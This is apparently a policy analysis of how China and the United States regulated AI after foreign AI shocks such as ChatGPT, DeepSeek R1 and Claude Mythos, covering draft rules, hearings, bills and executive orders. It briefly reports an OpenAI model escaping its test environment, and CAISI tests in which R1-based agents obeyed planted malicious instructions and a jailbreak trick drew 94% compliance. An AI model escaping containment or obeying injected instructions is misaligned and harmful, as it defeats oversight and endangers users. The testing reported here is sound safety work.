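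Americans could listen to Sputnik but not use it, while anyone can download an open-weight model such as R1. RUSI expected Western companies to build on DeepSeek's methods using their greater computing power. A model in domestic use also raises questions that Sputnik did not, such as who should test it and whether government employees may use it. Openness also helps policymakers because exaggerated claims are easier to correct. Eisenhower's evidence against the missile gap was secret, whereas British and American testers could publish Kimi K3's weaknesses in hacking a week after its release.

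Sputnik was a surprise in rocketry, but the agreements that followed limited nuclear tests, which people already feared. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped building rockets. Governments could monitor test limits because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, whereas training an AI model produces no comparable signal. If a Chinese release led Washington to limit AI development itself, its effect would therefore go further than Sputnik's.

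Sputnik's effect on nuclear testing was slow as well as indirect. On the first anniversary of the launch, the United States had its new space agency and education law but was still testing nuclear weapons. The testing moratorium began a few weeks later. Someone who checks the effects of Kimi K3 in July 2027 could also be too early to see a similar change.

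## China after AlphaGo, ChatGPT and Claude Mythos

Foreign AI programs surprised China three times between 2016 and 2026, and the success of DeepSeek's R1 seems to have surprised China's leaders as well. Chinese regulators wrote binding rules for AI early, so there is plenty of legal text to compare before and after each shock. But they publish very little about how they reached their decisions, so nobody can follow the argument behind a Chinese rule the way historians can follow Eisenhower's meetings.

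### When Beijing tightens and loosens

*China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a cycle. Chinese leaders tighten control over technology companies when they believe that China is technologically strong and its economy is growing. Strict rules then seem unlikely to weaken China's position, and the economy can absorb the damage they do. When leaders think China is behind and growth is weak, they loosen the rules so that companies can catch up.

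| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Treatment of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Large fines, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, general AI law postponed |
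| From early 2025 | Confident again, after R1 | Weak, with investment in AI start-ups falling | Labelling rules, closer watch on researchers |

The theory resembles the race model, in which a developer with a lead can be more cautious. But when Chinese leaders felt confident, much of the regulation they introduced was for political control. In March 2022, new rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, required platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations and to promote "positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce. Chinese regulations often combine safety provisions with duties to spread official values, which do not count as safety provisions.

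Four periods are not many to test a theory on, and the first fits badly because growth was strong in 2017 but there were few rules. Either confidence matters more than growth, or the technology was still too new to regulate, as the Carnegie Endowment also suggests. The strict period has other possible explanations, since President Xi Jinping was consolidating power and campaigning against inequality. In the same years the government also wrecked the private tutoring industry, which confidence in Chinese facial recognition cannot explain.

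### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

China's State Council published its national AI plan 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The evidence that the match prompted the plan is mostly this timing and the match's huge Chinese audience. Neither shows that officials wrote the plan because of AlphaGo, and the Carnegie Endowment's account of the plan's origins doesn't mention the match.

Much of what the plan relied on already existed. The government had been setting up venture capital funds since 2005, at an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan redirected this system towards AI. It also extended an industrial policy, Made in China 2025, and followed the success of state-backed companies such as Huawei in 5G mobile networks. Chinese start-ups received 11% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2016 and 48% in 2017. The plan came out in July 2017, so some of that year's investment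 was probably already under way.

AlphaGo may well have moved AI up the list of technologies that officials wanted to fund. Government drafts from before and after the match could show how much, but the government rarely releases them. The episode provides little evidence about safety rules because China had hardly any AI rules to weaken.

### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

ChatGPT's release is a much better test. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after the release, and a final version followed on 10 July.

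The mood in China was anxious after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, five years after the country adopted a national AI plan. New American chip controls also looked as if they might cripple Chinese developers, although stockpiles and weaker chips that were still legal later limited the damage.

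The comparison below uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and Sun and Zeng's analysis of the final text, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

| Subject | April draft | July final text | Change for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Only services to the public in China, including those from abroad | Looser, except for foreign providers |
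| Training data | Ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve data quality | Looser |
| Checks before launch | Security assessment and algorithm filing for every public service | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Looser on paper |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it at once, and report it to the CAC | No deadline for retraining, new duty to report |
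| Penalties | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension | Looser |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban | Looser |
| Inspections | Describe data, labelling rules and algorithms | Describe fewer things, but hand over data and algorithms if asked | Mixed |

The clearest weakening is in the rule on training data. The draft set a standard that nobody could have met, because developers gather text from across the internet and cannot guarantee that all of it is true. Narrowing the security checks and dropping the ban on profiling also weakened the rules. Dropping the fine matters much less, because the maximum was about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu, and it applied only where no other law set a penalty. The final rules kept suspension, which was always the more serious threat.

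So did the political requirements. Services still had to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the final text extended that duty to users.

The final text still made the law stricter than it had been. China had no binding regulation written specifically for generative AI until the measures took effect in August 2023, since the April draft was never in force. By 4 September, 11 companies had reportedly completed their filings and been approved to offer services to the public. ChatGPT therefore seems to have prompted new duties and then added to the pressure to lighten them. Meanwhile, the government postponed its plans for a general AI law, which is a clearer case of delay weakening regulation.

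The CAC wrote its strictest text soon after the shock, which counts against the view that fear of falling behind dictates Chinese rules. It also reused tools it already had, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. The draft required developers to use the existing algorithm registry and to label images and video under the existing deepfake rules.

Objections from outside the CAC then changed the text. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific amendments. Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Companies including Xiaomi and SenseTime also gave their views. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) infers the likely content of the formal comments from public statements, so its comparison of what companies asked for with what they got is approximate.

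Six other agencies also had input into the final rules and issued them jointly with the CAC. The economic planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), signed second. The final rules included three articles promoting innovation. In *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun found them more tolerant of immature services than the draft.

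The slow economy gave these ministries a strong argument. Officials would have been looking at the weak growth of 2022 and that winter's protests against Covid lockdowns. The most quoted figure, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023, came too late to affect the text, which the CAC had approved internally on 23 May.

Zhang (2024), a law professor, explained the leniency differently, arguing that China's AI laws gave the public little protection and that the government used them mainly to signal to companies that it wanted growth. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Zhang described "trigger-based regulation", in which officials leave a new technology alone until its problems become too visible to ignore. Regulators who work this way will swing between lenient and strict regardless of what a foreign rival does.

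The race model predicts that a country far behind will become more careful, but Chinese regulators became less careful between April and July. The usual justification is the race argument in Communist Party vocabulary, as in the title of an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

### Stricter rules after DeepSeek's success

R1 was a domestic surprise for Beijing. It narrowed the gap with the United States and restored leaders' confidence, so the cycle theory would predict tighter rules. But the economy was still weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025. That July, the Carnegie Endowment considered it too early to say whether the renewed confidence or the weak economy would matter more.

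The first controls protected DeepSeek as a national asset but did not make its models safer. Provincial officials reportedly screened its investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees surrendered their passports.

In March 2025, regulators adopted binding rules that require providers to label AI-generated content from that September. Some labels must be visible, and others go in the file's metadata. The timing fits the theory, but labelling was already part of the deepfake rules that took effect in January 2023, so the idea cannot have come from R1. Enforcement intensified in 2026, largely because of the labelling requirements, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

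China had also begun to address the risks of more dangerous capabilities before R1. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a Chinese standards body had already issued a first AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered frontier risks in some depth. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, contained more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users, including a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The new version also warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this warning significant but found the remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to a call for better assessment of security flaws. The framework is guidance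 that companies are not legally required to follow.

The party's top leaders also paid more attention to AI. In 2025 the Politburo held its first session on AI development and safety since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Xi told the session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Sixteen Chinese companies had announced safety commitments around the time of R1's release, but these closely resembled the ones that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024.

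China did not revive its plan for a general AI law when confidence returned. A Chinese legal expert quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* expected "small, fast, and targeted" regulations first and comprehensive legislation eventually. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that lawmakers had added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Meanwhile, three groups of scholars wrote their own model AI laws. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, and repeatedly calls for faster development.

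The rules on AI companions that regulators finalised in 2026 cast doubt on the usual reading of 2023. These targeted rules cover chatbots that users treat as friends or partners. The final version softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened protection for children, requiring parental consent for under-14s and banning virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A commentary from the University of Cologne describes a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment once a service passes a million registered users.

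By then Chinese leaders were confident about their AI, and regulators still softened a strict draft after consultation. Perhaps regulators routinely propose stricter rules than they expect to adopt. If so, they might have relaxed the generative AI rules in 2023 even if ChatGPT had come from a Chinese company. Two regulations are too few to settle this, but they make the 2023 softening weaker evidence that the shock had an effect.

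### Two kinds of alarm about Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let a group of companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft use it to secure software. People in China therefore learned on the same day that AI had become much better at hacking and that Chinese companies could not use the model.

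Few Chinese commentators doubted the claims, according to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. An anonymous security researcher feared that attacks which once took experts months would soon need almost no skill, and thought it sensible to let large companies test their defences first. An opinion piece on the technology site GeekPark also defended Anthropic's caution. The main concern in both was the technology.

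An article in Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, warned that if leading companies stop selling their best models, weaker laboratories can no longer distil them and will struggle even to learn how they work. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC also expected the gap in security technology to widen.

IDC's analysis shows why the two fears are hard to separate. Exclusion from Glasswing made the technology more dangerous for China, because Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing members could learn about the flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own.

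The remedies people proposed show more clearly what worried them. Anyone afraid of the technology itself should want limits on powerful Chinese models too, since criminals could use one to attack the same hospitals. Those afraid of falling behind should want a Chinese Mythos, as Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, did. He called the American model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in US hands alone, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). Five days later, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported the release of a Chinese model that rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities.

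Officials and people close to them tended to express both fears. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), a senior administrator at a Beijing institute for international relations, described Glasswing as an "exclusive AI club" and argued for technological independence. But Li also saw a chance to rebuild China's AI governance and avoid the Western habit of "development first, governance later".

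In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks from AI, starting with the threat to China's political system and including American technology controls. He did not mention China's own hacking operations.

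Chinese officials privately feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon, and they resented having no access to it even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Washington was accusing Chinese developers of stealing intellectual property, and the officials were also drafting sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first.

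### What Beijing had done by December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | AI dialogue with the United States | Talks |
| July | Work begins on a national safety benchmark for AI models | In development |
| September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| By late October | New AI export controls | In place of the informal talks reported since June |
| November | Plans for AI legislation and safety standards from development to deployment | No published text or date |

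ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported before the May summit that Mythos had put AI safety back on the agenda between the US and Chinese governments. China's domestic measures are harder to connect to Mythos because some of the concerns behind them are much older. The AI safety benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

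Framework 3.0, which concentrates on AI agents and robots, comes closer. It treats loss of human control as a core risk, whereas a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked that risk as a medium-to-low priority before Mythos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But the think tank and the CAC are different bodies, and Mythos was not the only new reason for concern, since an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment in July.

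The export controls respond to the other fear. From June, the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Controls of this kind count as redirection, like American chip controls. Their reach appears modest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said on 29 October that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

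Beijing has good reasons to want Chinese companies to keep releasing open models. Tech Policy Press pointed out that these releases win China goodwill and help companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. The Jamestown Foundation saw a possible compromise in "tiered governance", which would treat models according to their risk.

The November plans have the widest scope. An NDRC official named Wang described laws covering data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports. If the government enacts them, they could be China's first broad strengthening of AI regulation since 2023. The economy grew only 4.5% in the third quarter, so strict new rules would also suggest that confidence affects regulation more than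 economic growth does.

### Conflicting reports from a closed system

Outsiders who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai came away with different impressions of how seriously China takes these risks. Xi opened the conference on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release, and called for AI that "always remains under human control". In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a fast-growing network of Chinese testing institutes. But Alvin Wang Graylin reported that regulators still cared mainly about political content and that laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance.

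Several of Graylin's contacts also argued that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe, because companies short of computing power cut back on testing. Their argument is consistent with the race model, but they wanted more chips and so had an interest in making it.

Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing model weights, but in the same month Reuters and the Financial Times reported official talks on restricting access. Graylin offered three possible explanations for the discrepancy: the laboratories didn't know about the talks, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded.

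Even without a formal regulation, Chinese developers may not be free to release whatever they like. They talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval for a dangerous model, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Kimi K3 came out without visible scrutiny, but regulators may have reviewed it privately. Concordia AI reported in September that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was released in stages. Its developer may have chosen to be careful, or an official may have privately asked for the staged release.

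In July, ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what Beijing would do once a Chinese company had a model as capable as Mythos. One saw a 65% chance of a staged release starting with ministries and trusted companies. The writers' estimates of the chance that the state would keep such a model secret ranged from 10% to 45%.

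## The US federal record after DeepSeek R1

When the DeepSeek panic began on 27 January 2025, the federal government had almost no binding AI safety rules left to weaken, because President Trump had revoked the main one a week earlier. For the rest of the year, federal politicians cited the Chinese model to argue for lighter rules, more testing and, most often, measures against China. Only the measures against China led to a new law, which banned DeepSeek's products at the Pentagon.

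### A repeal promised since 2023

In December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed his AI order, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, calling the order "dangerous" and an obstacle to innovation.

The order that carried out the promise on 20 January 2025 was mostly about other subjects. In the text the White House sent to Congress, the statement of purpose contains complaints about diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI or China. Biden's AI order appears well down the list of cancelled actions, between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank.

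Within days, federal agencies had frozen the policies begun under Biden, Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group ARI told Fortune (2025). He called Trump's replacement order of 23 January "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan and 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump had therefore set the direction and timetable of federal policy before share prices fell.

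### The first week

On the Monday of the panic, Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" but also saw good news in it, since companies might not have to spend so much. The same day he threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, which would have made American data centres much more expensive. Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the race models, told Fortune that the tariffs and the drive to build AI were "in clear tension".

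David Sacks defended the revocation of Biden's order by saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer pointed out that China had its own safety rules.

In a Senate speech, Chuck Schumer said R1 was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress". Senator Ted Cruz blamed China's progress on the Biden administration's AI policies. Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted to keep China from getting the best American models, while the Republican John Cornyn thought American companies could build on DeepSeek's open model. Both also doubted DeepSeek's claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

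In the House, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for "stronger export controls on technologies critical to DeepSeek's AI infrastructure". Jay Obernolte, another Republican, said companies needed clarity. The law firm Mintz, which collected these statements in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda*, saw no sign that Congress would speed up AI legislation. It also noted that Trump had not yet addressed the future of the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

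None of these politicians announced a change of mind. Agenda theory predicts as much, although people rarely reverse themselves in public within a week.

### Four witnesses on DeepSeek

On 8 April, a House science subcommittee chaired by Obernolte held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Its four witnesses drew quite different lessons from the model.

| Witness | Lesson from R1 | Main proposals |
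|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, a free-market think tank | China has caught up | Preempt or suspend state AI rules, support open models, expand energy supply |
| Gregory Allen, CSIS | Export controls came too late and had loopholes | More money and staff to enforce them |
| Julia Stoyanovich, New York University | Openness is an American advantage | Transparency, data protection, research funding |
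| Tim Fist, Institute for Progress | Washington cannot judge foreign models quickly | A government team to test them, research on reliability |

Thierer's testimony is unusual because he admits an error in it. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to face a Chinese "Sputnik moment" in AI. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he wrote that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up. His policy advice didn't change. He had proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation in May 2024, when he thought the United States was comfortably ahead, and he now proposed one because the country had lost that lead. Since he gave the same advice in both situations, his support for a moratorium probably rested on a general preference for light regulation.

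In his testimony, *DeepSeek*, Allen described R1 as a delayed result of a badly designed rule from 2022. The first chip controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by blowing fuses on finished chips, which slowed their connections but left their processing power intact. Officials knew by December 2022 that these chips were defeating the purpose of the controls, but did not close the gap until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion. Allen also said the coverage of R1 was "out of proportion to its technical achievements".

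Fist made the most detailed case for testing. DeepSeek had published its research and was known to rely on American chips, yet Washington's first reaction depended on the company's own account of what its models could do. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) proposes a team to predict the abilities of foreign models before their release, and suggests that the AI Safety Institute could host it. Fist also wanted a large programme of interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers. This research could reveal hidden backdoors in Chinese models and make American ones more reliable, and therefore easier to sell abroad. Fist used competition with China to justify both kinds of safety work, but neither proposal would have placed a legal duty on American developers.

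Stoyanovich came closest to proposing such duties when she called for transparency and data protection. No witness made mandatory testing of American frontier models a main recommendation.

Members of both parties agreed that China was catching up and that the United States had to respond, according to Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). They disagreed about how to respond. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, called export controls "necessary but insufficient" and accused the administration of sabotaging American science with dismissals and cuts (Lofgren (2025), in *DeepSeek*). Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how the government should test the risks of Chinese models. Stevens (2025), in *DeepSeek*, also recalled that in the previous Congress the committee had approved a bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, and hoped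 to revive it.

Obernolte asked about the nearly 1,000 AI bills pending in the states, and Thierer proposed preemption or a moratorium. Darrell Issa, a Republican, concluded that strict domestic regulation might not stop China from exploiting Americans' data. According to Nimitz Tech's summary (2025), Democrats repeatedly brought up research budgets and staff cuts. The parties' most obvious disagreement over DeepSeek was about spending, as it had been over Sputnik.

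### The case for guardrails

Eight days later Moolenaar's committee published its own investigation, in which it called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. The committee recommended new export restrictions and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025).

On 25 June the same committee held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), contains some of the year's clearest arguments that competition with China is a reason for safety rules.

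Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told members of Congress that the country was in two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage, and there he wanted deregulation and faster adoption. The second was toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he described as "humanity against time". For this second race, he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing and a classified programme to test whether humans could lose control of advanced models or use them as weapons.

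Beall called R1 "our Sputnik moment", but one of his conclusions would have restricted American companies. He urged Congress to consider at what level of capability publishing model weights should stop being acceptable. His argument was entirely about China. Chinese developers could download American open-weight models and improve them with whatever chips they had, he said, so publishing weights undermined the chip controls.

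Jack Clark of Anthropic called winning the race "necessary, but not sufficient". His written testimony, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), compared how models handled 24 expert questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused four, while two of Anthropic's models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic ran the tests and sells a competing product, but the results were not especially favorable to its models either, since they answered about half the questions. Clark asked Congress to pay for government testing but described the existing arrangement as voluntary, with companies free to decide when to release a model.

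Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, raised the main objection with both witnesses, that "safety and speed are conflicting values". Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had made the car market bigger. The third witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. He also suspected, wrongly, that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

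Beall's answer was closer to the race model. He said the two countries' relative speed was what mattered, so the United States could slow China with export controls and "maintain that delta". He and Clark also warned that an accident in an unregulated industry would lead to much harsher rules later. Beall cited nuclear energy, where he thought a lax start had contributed to an accident and then to decades of overregulation. This was a shrewd argument to make to Republicans because it presents modest rules as protection against bigger ones.

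Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, went further than any witness. He said of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it is safe". He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AI that matches or exceeds human abilities to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

But the bill he introduced that day concerned only foreign models. It would ban federal agencies from using DeepSeek, though he argued for it with an example of harm to American teenagers. He showed that DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia while Anthropic's Claude would not.

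### Bills against Chinese AI

That bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews risks in government purchasing, 60 days to list AI from foreign adversaries (U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025)). Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception, such as one for research or testing. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) reports that the bill covers Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and that a Republican and a Democrat introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Companies and private citizens could still use DeepSeek.

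The table compares it with other bills from the year that named DeepSeek, targeted Chinese AI or came up at the June hearing.

| Bill | What it would do | Kind | Progress in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, January | Ban AI trade and joint research with China | Rival-directed restriction | Introduced by Senator Hawley |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, February | Remove the app from federal devices | Rival-directed restriction | Introduced in both chambers |
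| Chip Security Act, May | Make advanced chips report their location and sellers report diversion | Rival-directed restriction | Introduced in both chambers |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June | Keep Chinese and other adversaries' AI out of federal agencies | Rival-directed restriction | Sent to the House Oversight Committee |
| Remote Access Security Act | Stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services | Rival-directed restriction | Revived from the previous Congress, not enacted |
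| AGI Safety Act | Require human-level AI to follow human values and laws | Safety provision | Announced by Krishnamoorthi in June |

Five of the six bills target the rival. None became law on its own in 2025, but the annual defence act that Trump signed on 18 December adopted one of their ideas by requiring the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. This is the clearest case of redirection in the federal record, since Congress would not have named DeepSeek in a defence law without R1's release in January.

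A politician could support both these measures and safety rules. In September Josh Hawley, whose decoupling bill was the most drastic of these measures, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a federal testing programme before release. It was probably the strongest safety bill in Congress that year, but it never reached a vote.

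The administration's own record on chip exports was inconsistent. In April it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, as Moolenaar and others had urged after the panic. In May it dropped the Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most other countries. By July it had agreed to let H20 sales resume, so any effect R1 had on the April restriction lasted about three months. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a considerably better chip.

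### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into the year's main budget bill, without any federal safety standard to replace them. Because so little federal regulation was in force, this proposal could have weakened AI safety rules more than any other that year.

Competition with China was one of several arguments supporters made. In testimony on 21 May, Thierer warned that American companies were under pressure from both European regulators and state legislatures. The R Street Institute's account of the hearing lists keeping ahead of China as one reason to relieve that pressure, along with the cost of complying with many different laws and the value of a national market.

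At the June hearing Darin LaHood, a Republican, tied the moratorium to "winning this competition against the CCP" and asked whether not having one would hold the country back. The witnesses did not fully back him. Mahnken wanted more details. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow the country down in a race with China, but said the ideal was federal guardrails together with preemption. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but thought states should be free to act until there was one. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, said he hoped Clark's answer would inform his colleagues' votes.

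The House had already passed the budget bill on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states with AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money instead of facing an outright ban. Members of both parties opposed it. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want Congress to override their legislatures. Hawley and the House Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene also opposed it. Greene said she had voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium too blunt.

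Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, decided the outcome. She worried about children's safety online and about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions, then withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against it.

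Neither chamber's vote is a good measure of support for the moratorium. House members were voting on a huge tax and spending package. In the Senate, once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain from losing narrowly, and Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Still, five months after the panic, when the China argument was at its most popular in Washington and Republicans controlled both chambers, it could not hold a majority together against concerns about children, musicians and states' rights.

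### A testing body with a new purpose

The AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable in early 2025. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023, its parent agency faced cuts, and the new administration disliked the word "safety". On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation.

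The institute's work changed less than its new name, CAISI, suggested. It kept the voluntary testing agreements with American companies, and Clark told Congress he was "heartened" that it would also lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including those of Chinese models. Anthropic had asked for similar evaluations in March, as had Fist in April.

The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, most of them intended to speed up AI development, data centre construction and exports. It advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to avoid funding states whose rules might waste the money. It also assigns CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and calls for research on interpretability and control. The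 Commerce Department is to check Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda.

On 30 September CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, security and cost. Agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

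These tests measured safety in the ordinary sense, and an unsafe American model could have failed them too. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. He did not propose requiring American developers to pass the same tests.

### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. House leaders wanted to add it to the defence bill but gave up in early December for lack of support. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14148* describes the order as aimed at replacing "burdensome and fragmented" state regulation with one national framework.

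The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers most onerous. States with laws on that list can lose some broadband money. The order also directs Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so every state's AI rules remained in force when Trump signed it, but it immediately made passing and enforcing such rules riskier.

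Its opening section says that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. By December 2025, the race argument could be made in this general form, without DeepSeek as an example.

### Which changes R1 caused

The five-question test gives different verdicts on measures that politicians often discussed together.

| Measure | Before the panic | What changed | R1's role |
|---|---|---|---|
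| Revocation of Biden's order | Promised since 2023, signed on 20 January | Developers no longer had to report safety tests | Justified it afterwards |
| Review of Biden-era policies and the Action Plan | Ordered on 23 January | Federal policy turned towards speed | Little effect on direction or timing |
| Moratorium on state laws | Proposed in 2024 | Nothing, because the Senate removed it | Gave supporters another argument |
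| AI Safety Institute | Existed, with an uncertain future | Voluntary testing continued and extended to Chinese models | Probably helped |
| H20 licences | Controls growing since 2022 | Tighter in April, looser by July | Possible cause, short-lived |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Nothing comparable | DeepSeek's AI barred from military systems | Caused it |
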